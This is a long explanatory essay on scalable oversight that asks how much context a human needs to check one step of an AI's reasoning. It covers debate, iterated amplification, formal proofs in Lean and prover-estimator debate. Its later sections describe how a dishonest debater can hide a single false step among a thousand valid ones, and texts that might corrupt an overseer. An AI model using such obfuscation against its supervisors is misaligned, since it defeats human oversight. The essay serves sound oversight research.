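# How much context a person needs to verify one reasoning step

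## What required context means and why it matters for supervising AI

AI systems write proofs, programs and plans that are longer than most people have time to read and that draw on knowledge most people lack. A common proposal in scalable oversight, the part of AI safety concerned with supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, is to split a long argument into steps and have a person judge one step. A step is a single inference, meaning a statement together with the claim that it follows from what came before. The person who judges it is the checker, and whatever the checker sees besides the step (earlier steps, definitions, source text, a model answer) is the context. The approach can work only if the checker needs little context, even as the problems get harder.

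### Why anyone would check a single step

In process supervision, people train a language model by grading each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, so it rewards a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered about 800,000 step grades on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a second model to predict the grades and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions to each test problem. The pick was right on 78.2% of the problems. Their labellers read each solution from the top, so nobody judged a step in isolation. The pressure to show people less comes from how long grading takes. When Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had specialists grade solutions to olympiad problems, a first pass over one solution took 90 minutes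 on average, or roughly ten minutes a step. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central difficulty of process supervision is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation.

In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions whose full justification no judge could read. One of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One system claims that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it rests on one inference the judge can check. Irving and colleagues also imagined a judge who can follow only three statements at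 a time in a debate of a hundred statements. Such a judge is enough in theory, but they suspected that real people in that position would make more errors, and called the question empirical. In a recent human trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read an exchange of up to about 600 words. These judges read whole debates, so the trial does not answer that question.

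Iterated amplification starts with a person who cannot answer a hard question alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which that person splits the question into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the replies. The assistant then trains on the combined answers, which should be a little better than its own, and the cycle repeats. The question may concern something too big for the person to read. For example, someone may want to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could keep splitting such a question until each piece depended only on isolated facts from the document. Their experiments did not test this, because they used a hand-written algorithm to split the questions, on five toy problems. *Factored Cognition*, a project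 on the same idea by the research organisation Ought, limits each piece to what one person who doesn't know the big picture can do in 15 minutes at a computer.

All three schemes take little human effort if people can judge the pieces without the whole. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later form of debate, breaks a computation into individual steps and is designed to put few questions to a human. But the effort also depends on how much the person must read to answer each question. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps. If checking each step requires reading three earlier statements, checking them all requires reading about 30,000 statements in total, and a debate judge who rules on one step reads three. If each step requires reading everything before it, the total is about 50 million, and the debate judge may have to read nearly the whole argument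 to rule on a step near its end.

### The definition

For a step *s*, a checker *h* and a target reliability *r*, the required context is the size of the smallest context *c* with which *h* judges *s* correctly with probability at least *r*:

RC(*s*, *h*, *r*) = min { size(*c*) : Pr[*h* judges *s* correctly, given *c*] ≥ *r* }

The probability has to be taken across many people with similar training, because a person who has already judged a step can't judge it afresh.

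Measuring only the smallest context needed leaves out the work of finding the right few lines, which may be greater than the work of reading them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of work in a theorem about an idealised judge. One debater writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output it claims is wrong. The judge reads that gate's address, which is log₂ of the number of gates in bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and 3 to check it. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, to the address. However, the theorem assumes the judge already knows the wiring of the entire circuit, which would be a great deal for a person to know.

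More context does not always help. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) found that language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they saw only the earlier statements a step relies on. This does not show whether irrelevant lines distract people as much. For some steps, there may be no sufficient context, which would leave required context undefined. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long chains of model reasoning fail, annotators judged cards that showed each flagged step among its neighbours, and they could answer "undecided". They could not decide from the text on 11 of the cards about an abandoned line of reasoning, roughly an eighth of those drawn. A longer excerpt might have settled some of these.

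Judging a step "correctly" can mean different things when the step rests on an earlier mistake. Suppose a solution begins 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 to get 8. The second line follows from the first, but the first is false. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark both lines incorrect. Mukherjee and colleagues class the second as an accumulation error, separate from a fault in the step itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the issue by recording only where the first error occurs, because the meaning of a correct step may become ambiguous after it. A checker who must also vouch for the premises (the earlier statements on which a step directly relies) needs the premises of those premises, and so on back to the beginning, unless somebody passes along the verdicts on earlier steps. If "valid" means only that the step follows from its premises, true or false, the checker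 does not need to trace them back, so even a late step could conceivably have a small required context.

A test must also include invalid steps. A checker who always answers "valid" judges every valid step correctly with no context, so a test on valid steps alone would put the required context at zero. The test should therefore pair valid steps with invalid ones of the same kind and require reliability *r* on each group separately. Experts judged 58% of the 1,860 steps in Pandit and colleagues' collection correct, so a checker that approved every step would score 58%. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models in their 2025 tests, nearly did this, accepting 98% of the correct steps and catching 10% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 accepted 94% and caught 79%. The average of the two rates is 54% for Llama and 87% for GPT-5, compared with 50% for approving every step. Planting an error in a valid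 step is an easy way to make an invalid one, but Pandit and colleagues avoided this because planted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves.

### A worked example

The classical proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (that no fraction of whole numbers equals it) fits in seven lines. In the table, the meaning of the letters is taken as given.

| Line | Statement | Premises | Farthest premise | Knowledge from outside |
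|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose √2 = p/q, in lowest terms | none (an assumption) | – | – |
| 2 | p² = 2q² | 1 | 1 line back | squaring and rearranging |
| 3 | p is even | 2 | 1 line back | a number whose square is even is even |
| 4 | p = 2k | 3 | 1 line back | what "even" means |
| 5 | q² = 2k² | 2, 4 | 3 lines back | substitution |
| 6 | q is even | 5 | 1 line back | the same fact as for line 3 |
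| 7 | Contradiction | 1, 3, 6 | 6 lines back | two even numbers share a factor of 2 |

Line 5 is the easy case. Substituting 2k for p in line 2 gives 4k² = 2q², and halving both sides gives line 5. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this from lines 2 and 4, without line 3.

Line 7 has more premises, and they come from across the whole proof. Its required context is still only three short statements, but the checker needs all three. A checker who sees lines 3 and 6 without line 1 should reject the step even though it is correct, because two even numbers are a contradiction only if the fraction is in lowest terms, which line 1 states.

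If someone inserted fifty lines of unrelated algebra between lines 1 and 2, line 7 would still have three premises, but the farthest would be 56 lines back. This would matter to a reader who has to find or remember the premises, but not to a checker who receives them on a card. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models that answer questions about long documents. It separately measures how much evidence a question needs, how widely that evidence is scattered and how deep the chain of reasoning runs. Such measures are rough. Two models that charted the reasoning behind 6,550 questions agreed on its depth in 65.6% of cases.

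Line 3 has only one premise, line 2, but it is probably the hardest line in the proof for a newcomer because it relies on the unstated fact that a whole number whose square is even must itself be even. This is true because an odd number has the form 2m + 1, and its square, 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, is also odd. A mathematician supplies this fact without noticing. For a student who cannot, the required context is line 2 plus the fact, and perhaps its proof. If the author adds the fact to the proof as a separate line, line 3 has two premises instead of one, although the reasoning has not changed.

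Applying the same argument to √4, which is 2, produces an invalid version of line 3. Line 2 becomes p² = 4q², and line 3 becomes "p is divisible by 4", which does not follow because p = 2 and q = 1 satisfy the equation. A checker who vaguely remembers that divisibility passes from a square to its root will approve both versions of line 3, correctly for √2 and wrongly for √4, and only the wrong approval reveals that the checker lacked necessary context.

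A step in an advanced subject can also require little background knowledge. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics: a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, therefore the free functor is unique. A person who knows none of these terms can plausibly check the step by its form, though Irving and colleagues wondered how good people are at this.

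Even the seven-line proof has unstated premises. Line 3 holds only because q is a whole number, and line 6 only because k is. A checker who sees only line 6 has to be told that k is a whole number, which someone reading from the top would already know.

The context a step needs also depends on how the step is written. An author could compress lines 2 to 6 into "so p and q are both even", with line 1 as the only premise. The checker would then need less context but would have to rebuild five lines of argument from memory or skill. Any claim that a step needs little context should therefore also say how much reasoning the step contains.

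Required context can be measured in several units. Line 7 needs three statements, which amount to about a dozen words and a few seconds of reading. These measures usually rise and fall together, but a definition such as that of a left adjoint counts as one statement and can take a student days to absorb. Bits suit Brown-Cohen and colleagues' idealised judge, while minutes better reflect the effort a human checker spends.

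### Indirect measures

No published study seems to have varied both the context given to human checkers and the difficulty of the steps they check, so the evidence comes from indirect measures of required context.

- Some experimenters withhold context and record how accurate the checkers are, which can show that the missing part mattered but leaves open how little of it would have been enough.
- Counts of the premises behind each step ignore background knowledge and treat a long definition and a short equation alike.
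- The material that labelling projects supply to their labellers is a record of what the organisers thought useful, and the labellers may have used less of it or needed more.
- Eye movements reveal which earlier lines a reader returns to while checking a proof, though a reader may look back without needing to and has no reason to look back at a line already memorised.
- Agreement between checkers is easy to compute, but two people can share a mistake, and a high figure for checkers with ample context says little about checkers with less.

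## The case that the context for each step can be kept small

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification, made the most demanding version of this case. He argued that a human supervisor should see only tiny inputs, mainly for security. Some texts short enough to read in a day would probably mislead or corrupt almost any reader, such as a brilliant but wrong argument for sabotaging the project, a blackmail threat, or a string of words that happens to exploit a quirk of the human mind. A supervisor who reads long documents from a capable AI system may eventually encounter such a text, while inputs of a few words leave much less room for one.

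Adding more supervisors does not remove the danger. A vote among ten people corrects most of their occasional random mistakes, but it does not help against an argument that would fool any of them. Whoever falls for such an argument can also pass it on.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In 2018 William Saunders, trying to work out what Christiano's proposals required, identified two kinds of overseer in them. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as time allows and delegates parts of the task. Ought's 15-minute workers fit this description. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and the answers helpers return.

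A low-bandwidth overseer can handle a long text by forwarding it unread. Suppose the overseer must check whether conclusion X follows from premises A and B, where each letter stands for a long statement that somebody else holds. The overseer can ask whether A has the form "if P, then Q", whether B is the same as P, and whether X is the same as Q. If all the answers are yes, the step is valid, and the overseer has read only a few words. The people who compare the statements can split up their work in the same way.

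Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could write down the overseer's response to each one and use the list in place of the person. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. The security also comes from the set being finite, since people could in principle examine every entry in advance.

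Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, and he was unsure about sizes in between. He based the lower figure on how many inputs people could test. One person working full time and inventing an input every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that people looking for harmful inputs would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search. A year's work by ten people would then equal a random search of 20 million to 2 billion inputs, a range that includes 10⁸.

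The number of bits needed to pick out one input is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the set, which is about 27 bits for 10⁸ inputs and about 100 for 10³⁰. The last two columns show Saunders's conversions of the two sizes into more familiar units.

| Unit | Bits per unit | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | about 2.6 | 10 | 38 |
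| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 20 |

The two word counts differ because English is predictable. A free choice among 10,000 words takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, so 27 bits are enough for only two words. In an ordinary sentence, the earlier words rule out most candidates for the next one, and Saunders's figures imply that each word then adds about 2.6 bits. The larger word count applies only if the overseer never sees an unusual sentence, and an attacker would presumably prefer unusual sentences.

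These limits are very tight. The last line of the √2 proof needs three short premises, about a dozen words in total. They take up 32 bits at the rate for typical English, slightly more than Christiano's safe figure, and 160 bits if counted as arbitrary words, far more than his unsafe figure. The rate for mathematical prose is probably somewhere between the two.

Christiano also had an argument for why hard questions might break down into pieces this small. The question "When did this happen?" could come up while someone investigates whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A person who sees only the small question cannot tell which large one it came from, so information has been lost, and Christiano treated this loss as a fall in complexity. He imagined a random process that generates questions, and defined the complexity of a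 question Q as −log₂ P(Q), where P(Q) is the probability that the process produces Q. Half the time, the process generates a larger question and picks one of its N subquestions at random. A subquestion Q′ that could come from any of the larger questions Q₁, Q₂, … therefore satisfies

P(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · [P(Q₁) + P(Q₂) + …]

Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent whenever the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, so each split must discard about five bits of information about the parent. If every split does this, complexity keeps falling until the pieces are too simple to divide. The scheme is secure if those pieces are simpler than the simplest harmful input.

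Christiano said that this could not be the right definition of complexity. He later said that splitting questions this way could not provide security by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The condition also looks hard to meet for steps in specialised arguments. If a step is full of terms that only one paper defines, a reader can tell what it came from, so separating it from the paper removes little information.

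### From a cat to a pixel

People seem to recognise a picture all at once, which makes images a hard case for judging from tiny inputs. Christiano tried a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate, in which two debaters argue about an image the judge can't see. One claims it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first has to support them with something simpler, for example that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The dispute might then move to one of the lines, and then to a short stretch of it where the picture supposedly changes from dark to light. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge looks at.

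In an image of about a million pixels in 16 shades of grey, one pixel's position takes 20 bits and its shade takes 4. The total of 24 bits is within Christiano's safe limit. The judge, or other judges, must also accept each link between claims, but each link involves only two short sentences.

Some disputes don't come down to a single pixel. The second debater could agree that the ears are pointy but reply that foxes have pointy ears too. The debaters would then argue about what distinguishes a cat from a fox, perhaps the length of the muzzle, and a pixel can settle that only if they disagree about what is in the picture. Claims that use the word "roughly" are also hard to settle this way, because one stray pixel does not refute a claim about an approximate line. Christiano, the idea's main proponent, played three rounds and believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds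 show how the method could work, but they are too few to show how often it does.

### Proofs that name every premise

The argument is firmer in mathematics, because mathematicians have rules for making the pieces small. In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs as numbered steps arranged in levels. Each step has its own proof underneath. That proof either names the earlier steps and known facts it uses or divides the step into smaller numbered steps. A reader who doubts a step can read the proof under it. In this style, line 5 of the √2 proof would read "q² = 2k², by 2 and 4".

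This saves the checker from searching for the premises, but the list may be incomplete. Someone writing line 6 might easily forget to mention that k is a whole number.

Formal proofs close this gap. A definition that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago, as Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recounts it, describes a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either belong to a fixed set of axioms or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, "p² = 2q²" and "if p² = 2q², then p² is even" together give "p² is even". No line ever needs more than two premises, however hard the theorem is. (How many premises people use in ordinary proofs is a separate, empirical matter.)

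The statements can still be long. A line about an advanced object either includes the object's definition or uses a name defined elsewhere. But a checker can confirm a formal step by comparing symbols, without understanding it. If the formal language has 100 symbols, each carries about 6.6 bits, so a person comparing two symbols sees about 13 bits. Even Christiano's low-bandwidth overseers could therefore check a formal proof of any difficulty, if enough of them shared the work and the scheme reliably gave them the right pairs of symbols. So any reasoning that someone can write as a formal proof can be checked with little context per step.

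### The price of small steps

Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. Researchers call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a pioneer of checking proofs by computer. The factor depends on the subject and on how many theorems the proof's writer can take from an existing library.

In *FORMALTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 143 theorems from conference papers in theoretical computer science and produced proofs of them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The proofs averaged 1,888 lines and about 30 nodes, the intermediate results that make up the plan of a proof. That is about 64 lines of Lean per node. This ratio is only a rough substitute for a de Bruijn factor, because it compares lines of Lean with the number of nodes rather than with the length of the original text.

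A formal proof has to spell out even familiar facts. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) shows the start of a Lean proof that √2 is irrational. Line 14 is still part of the attempt to prove that the numerator and denominator share no factor, and Lean has marked that attempt as an error. The seven-line version covered this point with the words "in lowest terms".

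A far larger example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof, which he said would be far too long for anyone to check. One person would need about 23 years to read the code at ten seconds a line, 40 hours a week.

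Small steps are attractive because a thousand people could share the lines and finish in about six working days. But if each person judged 99.9% of their lines correctly, together they would still make about 17,000 mistakes. There are also more elementary steps than lines, because one line of Lean can call a routine that carries out many small inferences.

Carrying out the whole process would take too much work, but Christiano argued that nobody has to. Iterated amplification and debate both spare people most of it. However, amplification relies on a trained assistant to answer correctly when no person is checking, and debate relies on the opposing debater to find the flaw.

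### What a person still checks when Lean checks the steps

A computer can check formal steps if confirming them doesn't require understanding them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every inference. A person then only has to decide whether the theorem Lean verified is the one people wanted.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. An internal version of the company's Astra model generated the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into 249 pages of manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, points out that the release lists twelve main formal statements, so a person checking the translation can read those instead of the manuscripts.

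This greatly reduces the context a reader needs for the steps, but they still need context to check the definitions used in the twelve statements. For example, one result concerns non-sofic groups, and a reader who has never met the term cannot tell whether its Lean definition is right.

A bad translation can be hard to spot because the proof can still be valid. The Lean theorem in Friedman's example is that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2. If the translator had written "whole number" instead of "rational number", the theorem would still be true and would be easy to prove, but it would be much weaker than the original. Lean would accept the proof, and checking its steps would not reveal the substitution.

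AI models are not yet dependable translators. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the best model translated 11.2% of the theorems correctly in eight attempts, while the best result for proving theorems that experts had already translated was 28.7%. The 11.2% figure may be somewhat low, because a translation counted as correct only if software could prove it equivalent to the experts' version. The tests did not include Astra.

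The person also has to check that the proof contains no hidden assumptions. An author can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or leave a gap marked by the placeholder "sorry". Jason Rute (2025) advised on the Lean community's chat forum that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. These checks are largely mechanical. A standard command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and noze reported that the ten main files used only the three standard axioms and had no gaps.

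Software can also do part of the work of comparing statements. The tool Comparator checks a submitted proof against a statement fixed beforehand. But its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, warns that definitions may differ from what a reader would expect. When OpenAI released the ten results, none had been peer reviewed, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the intended question.

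A person has the least to check when the theorem is famous. Lean's library, Mathlib, for example, already contained a standard definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reported that two independent comparison tools matched Alpöge's theorem to this definition and that several proof-checking programs accepted the proof. Using several programs matters because the kernel can have bugs. Mathematicians who trust the tools need to read only the definition, not the 17 million lines.

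On 6 October 2026, some six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published 722 papers. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faulty statements and hypotheses among the reasons. According to the Xena post, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code requires.

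Some mathematicians and computer scientists want a proof to do more than establish that a theorem is true. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he will not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes credible when people read it, criticise it and absorb it into their shared understanding, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. For supervising AI, this objection matters more if the supervisor has to notice that the AI system has proved something irrelevant, which takes understanding, than if the only question is whether a clearly stated theorem is true.

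### Claims that nobody can formalise

Christiano thought that the argument from mathematics applied widely. In his view, any reasoning a person can formalise can also be divided among many people, because intuition is only a faster way to reach the conclusions of formal reasoning. He accepted that people can apply some of their knowledge only to a whole input, as when a translator reads a sentence, and hoped that a large group could manage without that knowledge.

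However, most claims that supervisors care about have no formal version. Suppose an AI system concludes that corrosion is the largest risk in a bridge design, and cites local weather records, inspection reports from similar bridges and the supplier's history. To state this in Lean, someone would first have to define "largest risk" and decide how much each kind of evidence should count. Those decisions are most of what an engineer would want to check, and Lean's kernel would not check them. Hilbert's rule of two premises applies only after someone has made those decisions, so it gives no reason to expect that an engineer could judge the conclusion from a few lines.

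## The case that required context grows with difficulty

Even if formal steps need little context, the steps in a bridge assessment, a translation or a new theory may need a lot. There are three separate reasons to expect this, and any of them could make the required context grow as problems get harder.

### Knowledge that people can apply only to the whole

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the best-known objection to splitting work into small pieces, using translation as his example. A bilingual person has learned from many examples how English phrases correspond to French ones, but cannot inspect this knowledge. They can only use it by reading a sentence and seeing which translation comes to mind. If someone cuts the sentence into words and gives each word to a different translator, most of this knowledge goes unused.

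Suppose a character in a novel says, "You're welcome to try." A translator has to know whether this is an offer or a threat. A fluent reader of the whole scene can usually tell, but might struggle to list the cues. Without that list, nobody can pick out the few lines a checker would need to judge the step "this is a threat".

Dai also pointed out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice when a sentence is ambiguous. He worried that a low-bandwidth overseer would therefore read requests too literally. Similarly, a checker who sees only the one line from the novel may confidently take it for an offer and never ask for more context.

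In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credited Dai with the example and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. After enough rounds of splitting, the overseer might know no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. This would work only if the group made good use of outside sources, including human experts. But an expert who reads the whole text is exposed to the long inputs that Christiano wanted to avoid.

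Making steps small is easy if that is the only requirement. A huge crowd could run a French translation program by hand, with each person doing one multiplication or addition. Each person would need only two numbers as context, and the crowd would translate as well as the machine. But nobody would be using any knowledge of French, so nobody could tell whether the translation was good.

The translation example shows that a useful piece has a minimum size, perhaps a sentence or a scene. It does not show that this size grows with difficulty. That happens only if harder tasks depend on larger wholes, as some do. A translator has to know the whole novel to judge whether a joke in the last chapter echoes one in the first. But a sentence in a technical manual may be hard only because of one rare term, in which case a glossary entry is enough.

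### Definitions built on definitions

A step in algebraic number theory might read, "This ring of integers has a trivial class group, so its elements factor into primes in only one way." The step is about twenty words long and has one stated premise, but a newcomer needs perhaps half a dozen definitions to understand it. The usual definition of a class group relies on fractional ideals, which are defined in terms of rings, and "ring of integers" has its own definition.

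The number of definitions needed to explain a term can grow quickly when definitions build on one another. If every definition used two terms that no other definition used, a term five levels up would take 31 definitions to explain, and a term ten levels up would take 1,023. Real definitions share many of their terms, so the number grows more slowly.

A checker could confirm the argument about free functors by its form alone. This step can be checked that way only if someone adds the missing premise, "if the class group is trivial, factorisation is unique". The checker can then approve the step without understanding it, but someone else has to check the premise, and that person needs the definitions.

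Experts already know the definitions, so the context they need stays small. In *Debate update* (2020), a report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano warned that this knowledge is hard to pass on. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument a layperson can check at every step. Experts' concepts make their arguments compact, but experts may trust those concepts because of long experience, which no chain of simpler steps reproduces.

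An AI system might also develop concepts that no human expert knows, as Shinichi Mochizuki did in his disputed proof of the abc conjecture. The checker would then need more context to learn those concepts, or would have to follow an argument that avoids them but could take far more steps.

### Many weak clues

Suppose twenty independent observations bear on whether corrosion is the largest risk to a bridge, and each is 25% more likely to turn up if corrosion is the largest risk than if it isn't. If the probability starts at 50%, one observation raises it to 56%, three raise it to 66%, and all twenty raise it to just under 99%. A checker who saw only three would correctly call the conclusion uncertain, even though all twenty make it nearly certain.

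A conclusion needs more clues when each clue is weaker. Raising its probability from 50% to above 99% takes 7 clues if each is twice as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false, 21 if each is 25% more likely, and 49 if each is 10% more likely. If hard questions often have only weak clues, their conclusions often rest on more material.

Each person does not necessarily need more context for this, because different people could weigh one observation each and someone could multiply the results and report that the evidence favours corrosion by 87 to 1. Multiplying is correct only if the observations are independent. If the twenty are really ten findings that two inspectors each reported, the odds are about 9 to 1, or 90%, and nobody who reads only one report can see the duplication.

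Comparing the reports in pairs would take 190 small comparisons and would catch simple duplicates. It could still miss a pattern that appears only across many reports, such as one instrument's readings all being slightly too high. Ought also encountered scattered evidence in its experiments.

### What growth would cost

If an argument has *n* steps and each needs *c*(*n*) statements of context, checking the whole argument means reading *n* × *c*(*n*) statements. The table compares three possible rates of growth, which are illustrations rather than estimates.

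| Context per step | Statements per step at 1,000 steps | Total at 1,000 steps | Total at 2,000 steps | Longest argument if a checker can take in 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 6,000 | no limit |
| log₂ *n* | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 22,000 | about a million steps |
| *n*/10 | 100 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 200 steps |

If each step draws on a tenth of the argument, checking a thousand-step argument means reading 100 statements per step, or 100,000 in total. Sharing the work among more people might make that total manageable, but it doesn't reduce how much one person must take in to check a step. If nobody can take in more than 20 statements at once, checking fails beyond 200 steps, however many people help. The limit also applies to debate, because checking the one disputed step in a thousand-step argument would still require 100 statements.

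Logarithmic growth would be almost as good as none, and in one idealised setting slower growth is impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if an answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, the judge of a debate must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so it leads to at most two choices of what to read next. A judge who reads ten bits therefore has only about a thousand places to look, and any input bits beyond those can never affect the verdict. As in their circuit protocol, the growth can come entirely from finding the step rather than checking it.

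### Splitting the step again

The main reply to the argument that required context grows with difficulty is that a step that needs too much context is too big, and its author should add intermediate claims.

For example, take 100 statements about people's ages: person 1 is older than person 2, person 2 is older than person 3, and so on, until person 100 is older than person 1. They cannot all be true, but any 99 of them can. So a checker needs all 100 to confirm the contradiction in one step, which is five times the limit in the table. But the author can first conclude that person 1 is older than person 3, then that person 1 is older than person 4, and so on up to person 100, which contradicts the last statement. This argument has 99 steps with two premises each, so the total reading rises from 100 statements to 198, but each step requires only two.

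This works because "person 1 is older than person 50" preserves everything the rest of the argument needs from the first 49 statements. In general, the approach works only if such a short intermediate claim exists and people can check it.

The class-group step probably meets this condition. Textbooks prove the missing premise in smaller steps, most of which use only a few of the definitions.

The inspection reports are harder to summarize. "The first ten reports moderately support corrosion" is short, but it omits who wrote them, which matters if the same inspectors wrote the next ten. The author can add the names, but the instruments or dates may matter too. Unless the author knows in advance which details will matter, a safe summary may be nearly as long as the reports.

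In the novel, the short statement "the speaker is threatening him" gives the translator all they need, but checking it may still require the whole scene.

It is an open question how often hard arguments have suitable intermediate claims. Christiano listed a similar condition for his own scheme among the things still to be shown.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even if every step needs little context, people can still reach the wrong verdict on the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of non-expert human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

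Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why the flaw is hard to find.

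They also described a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A whose truth neither side can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then defends each assertion with two more, built in a similar way from new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Every inference is valid and has only two premises.

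Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the claims in two honest arguments about the physics questions, and each argument already had around 30. The largest disagreement over any claim at the ends of the branches was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge can hardly tell 96% from 100% on a single claim, but the difference matters in a long argument. If 30 claims each had an independent 96% chance of being true, all of them would be true only 29% of the time.

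Obfuscation is a different problem from a shortage of context. A checker who lacks context misjudges a step that they would judge correctly with more material. In an obfuscated argument, checkers may correctly judge every step they see and still never reach the false one, so more context for each step does not help.

Checking every step would help people find the error, as long as they can judge the claims at the ends of the branches. Barnes and Christiano saw no easier way to find it in the dishonest physics arguments. Obfuscation is therefore a greater threat to debate and iterated amplification, which are meant to spare people from checking most steps, than to a project that grades every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' logarithmic result avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the faulty gate.

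Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats on that subclaim. A person judges only the last subclaim. The prover gets a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

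Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

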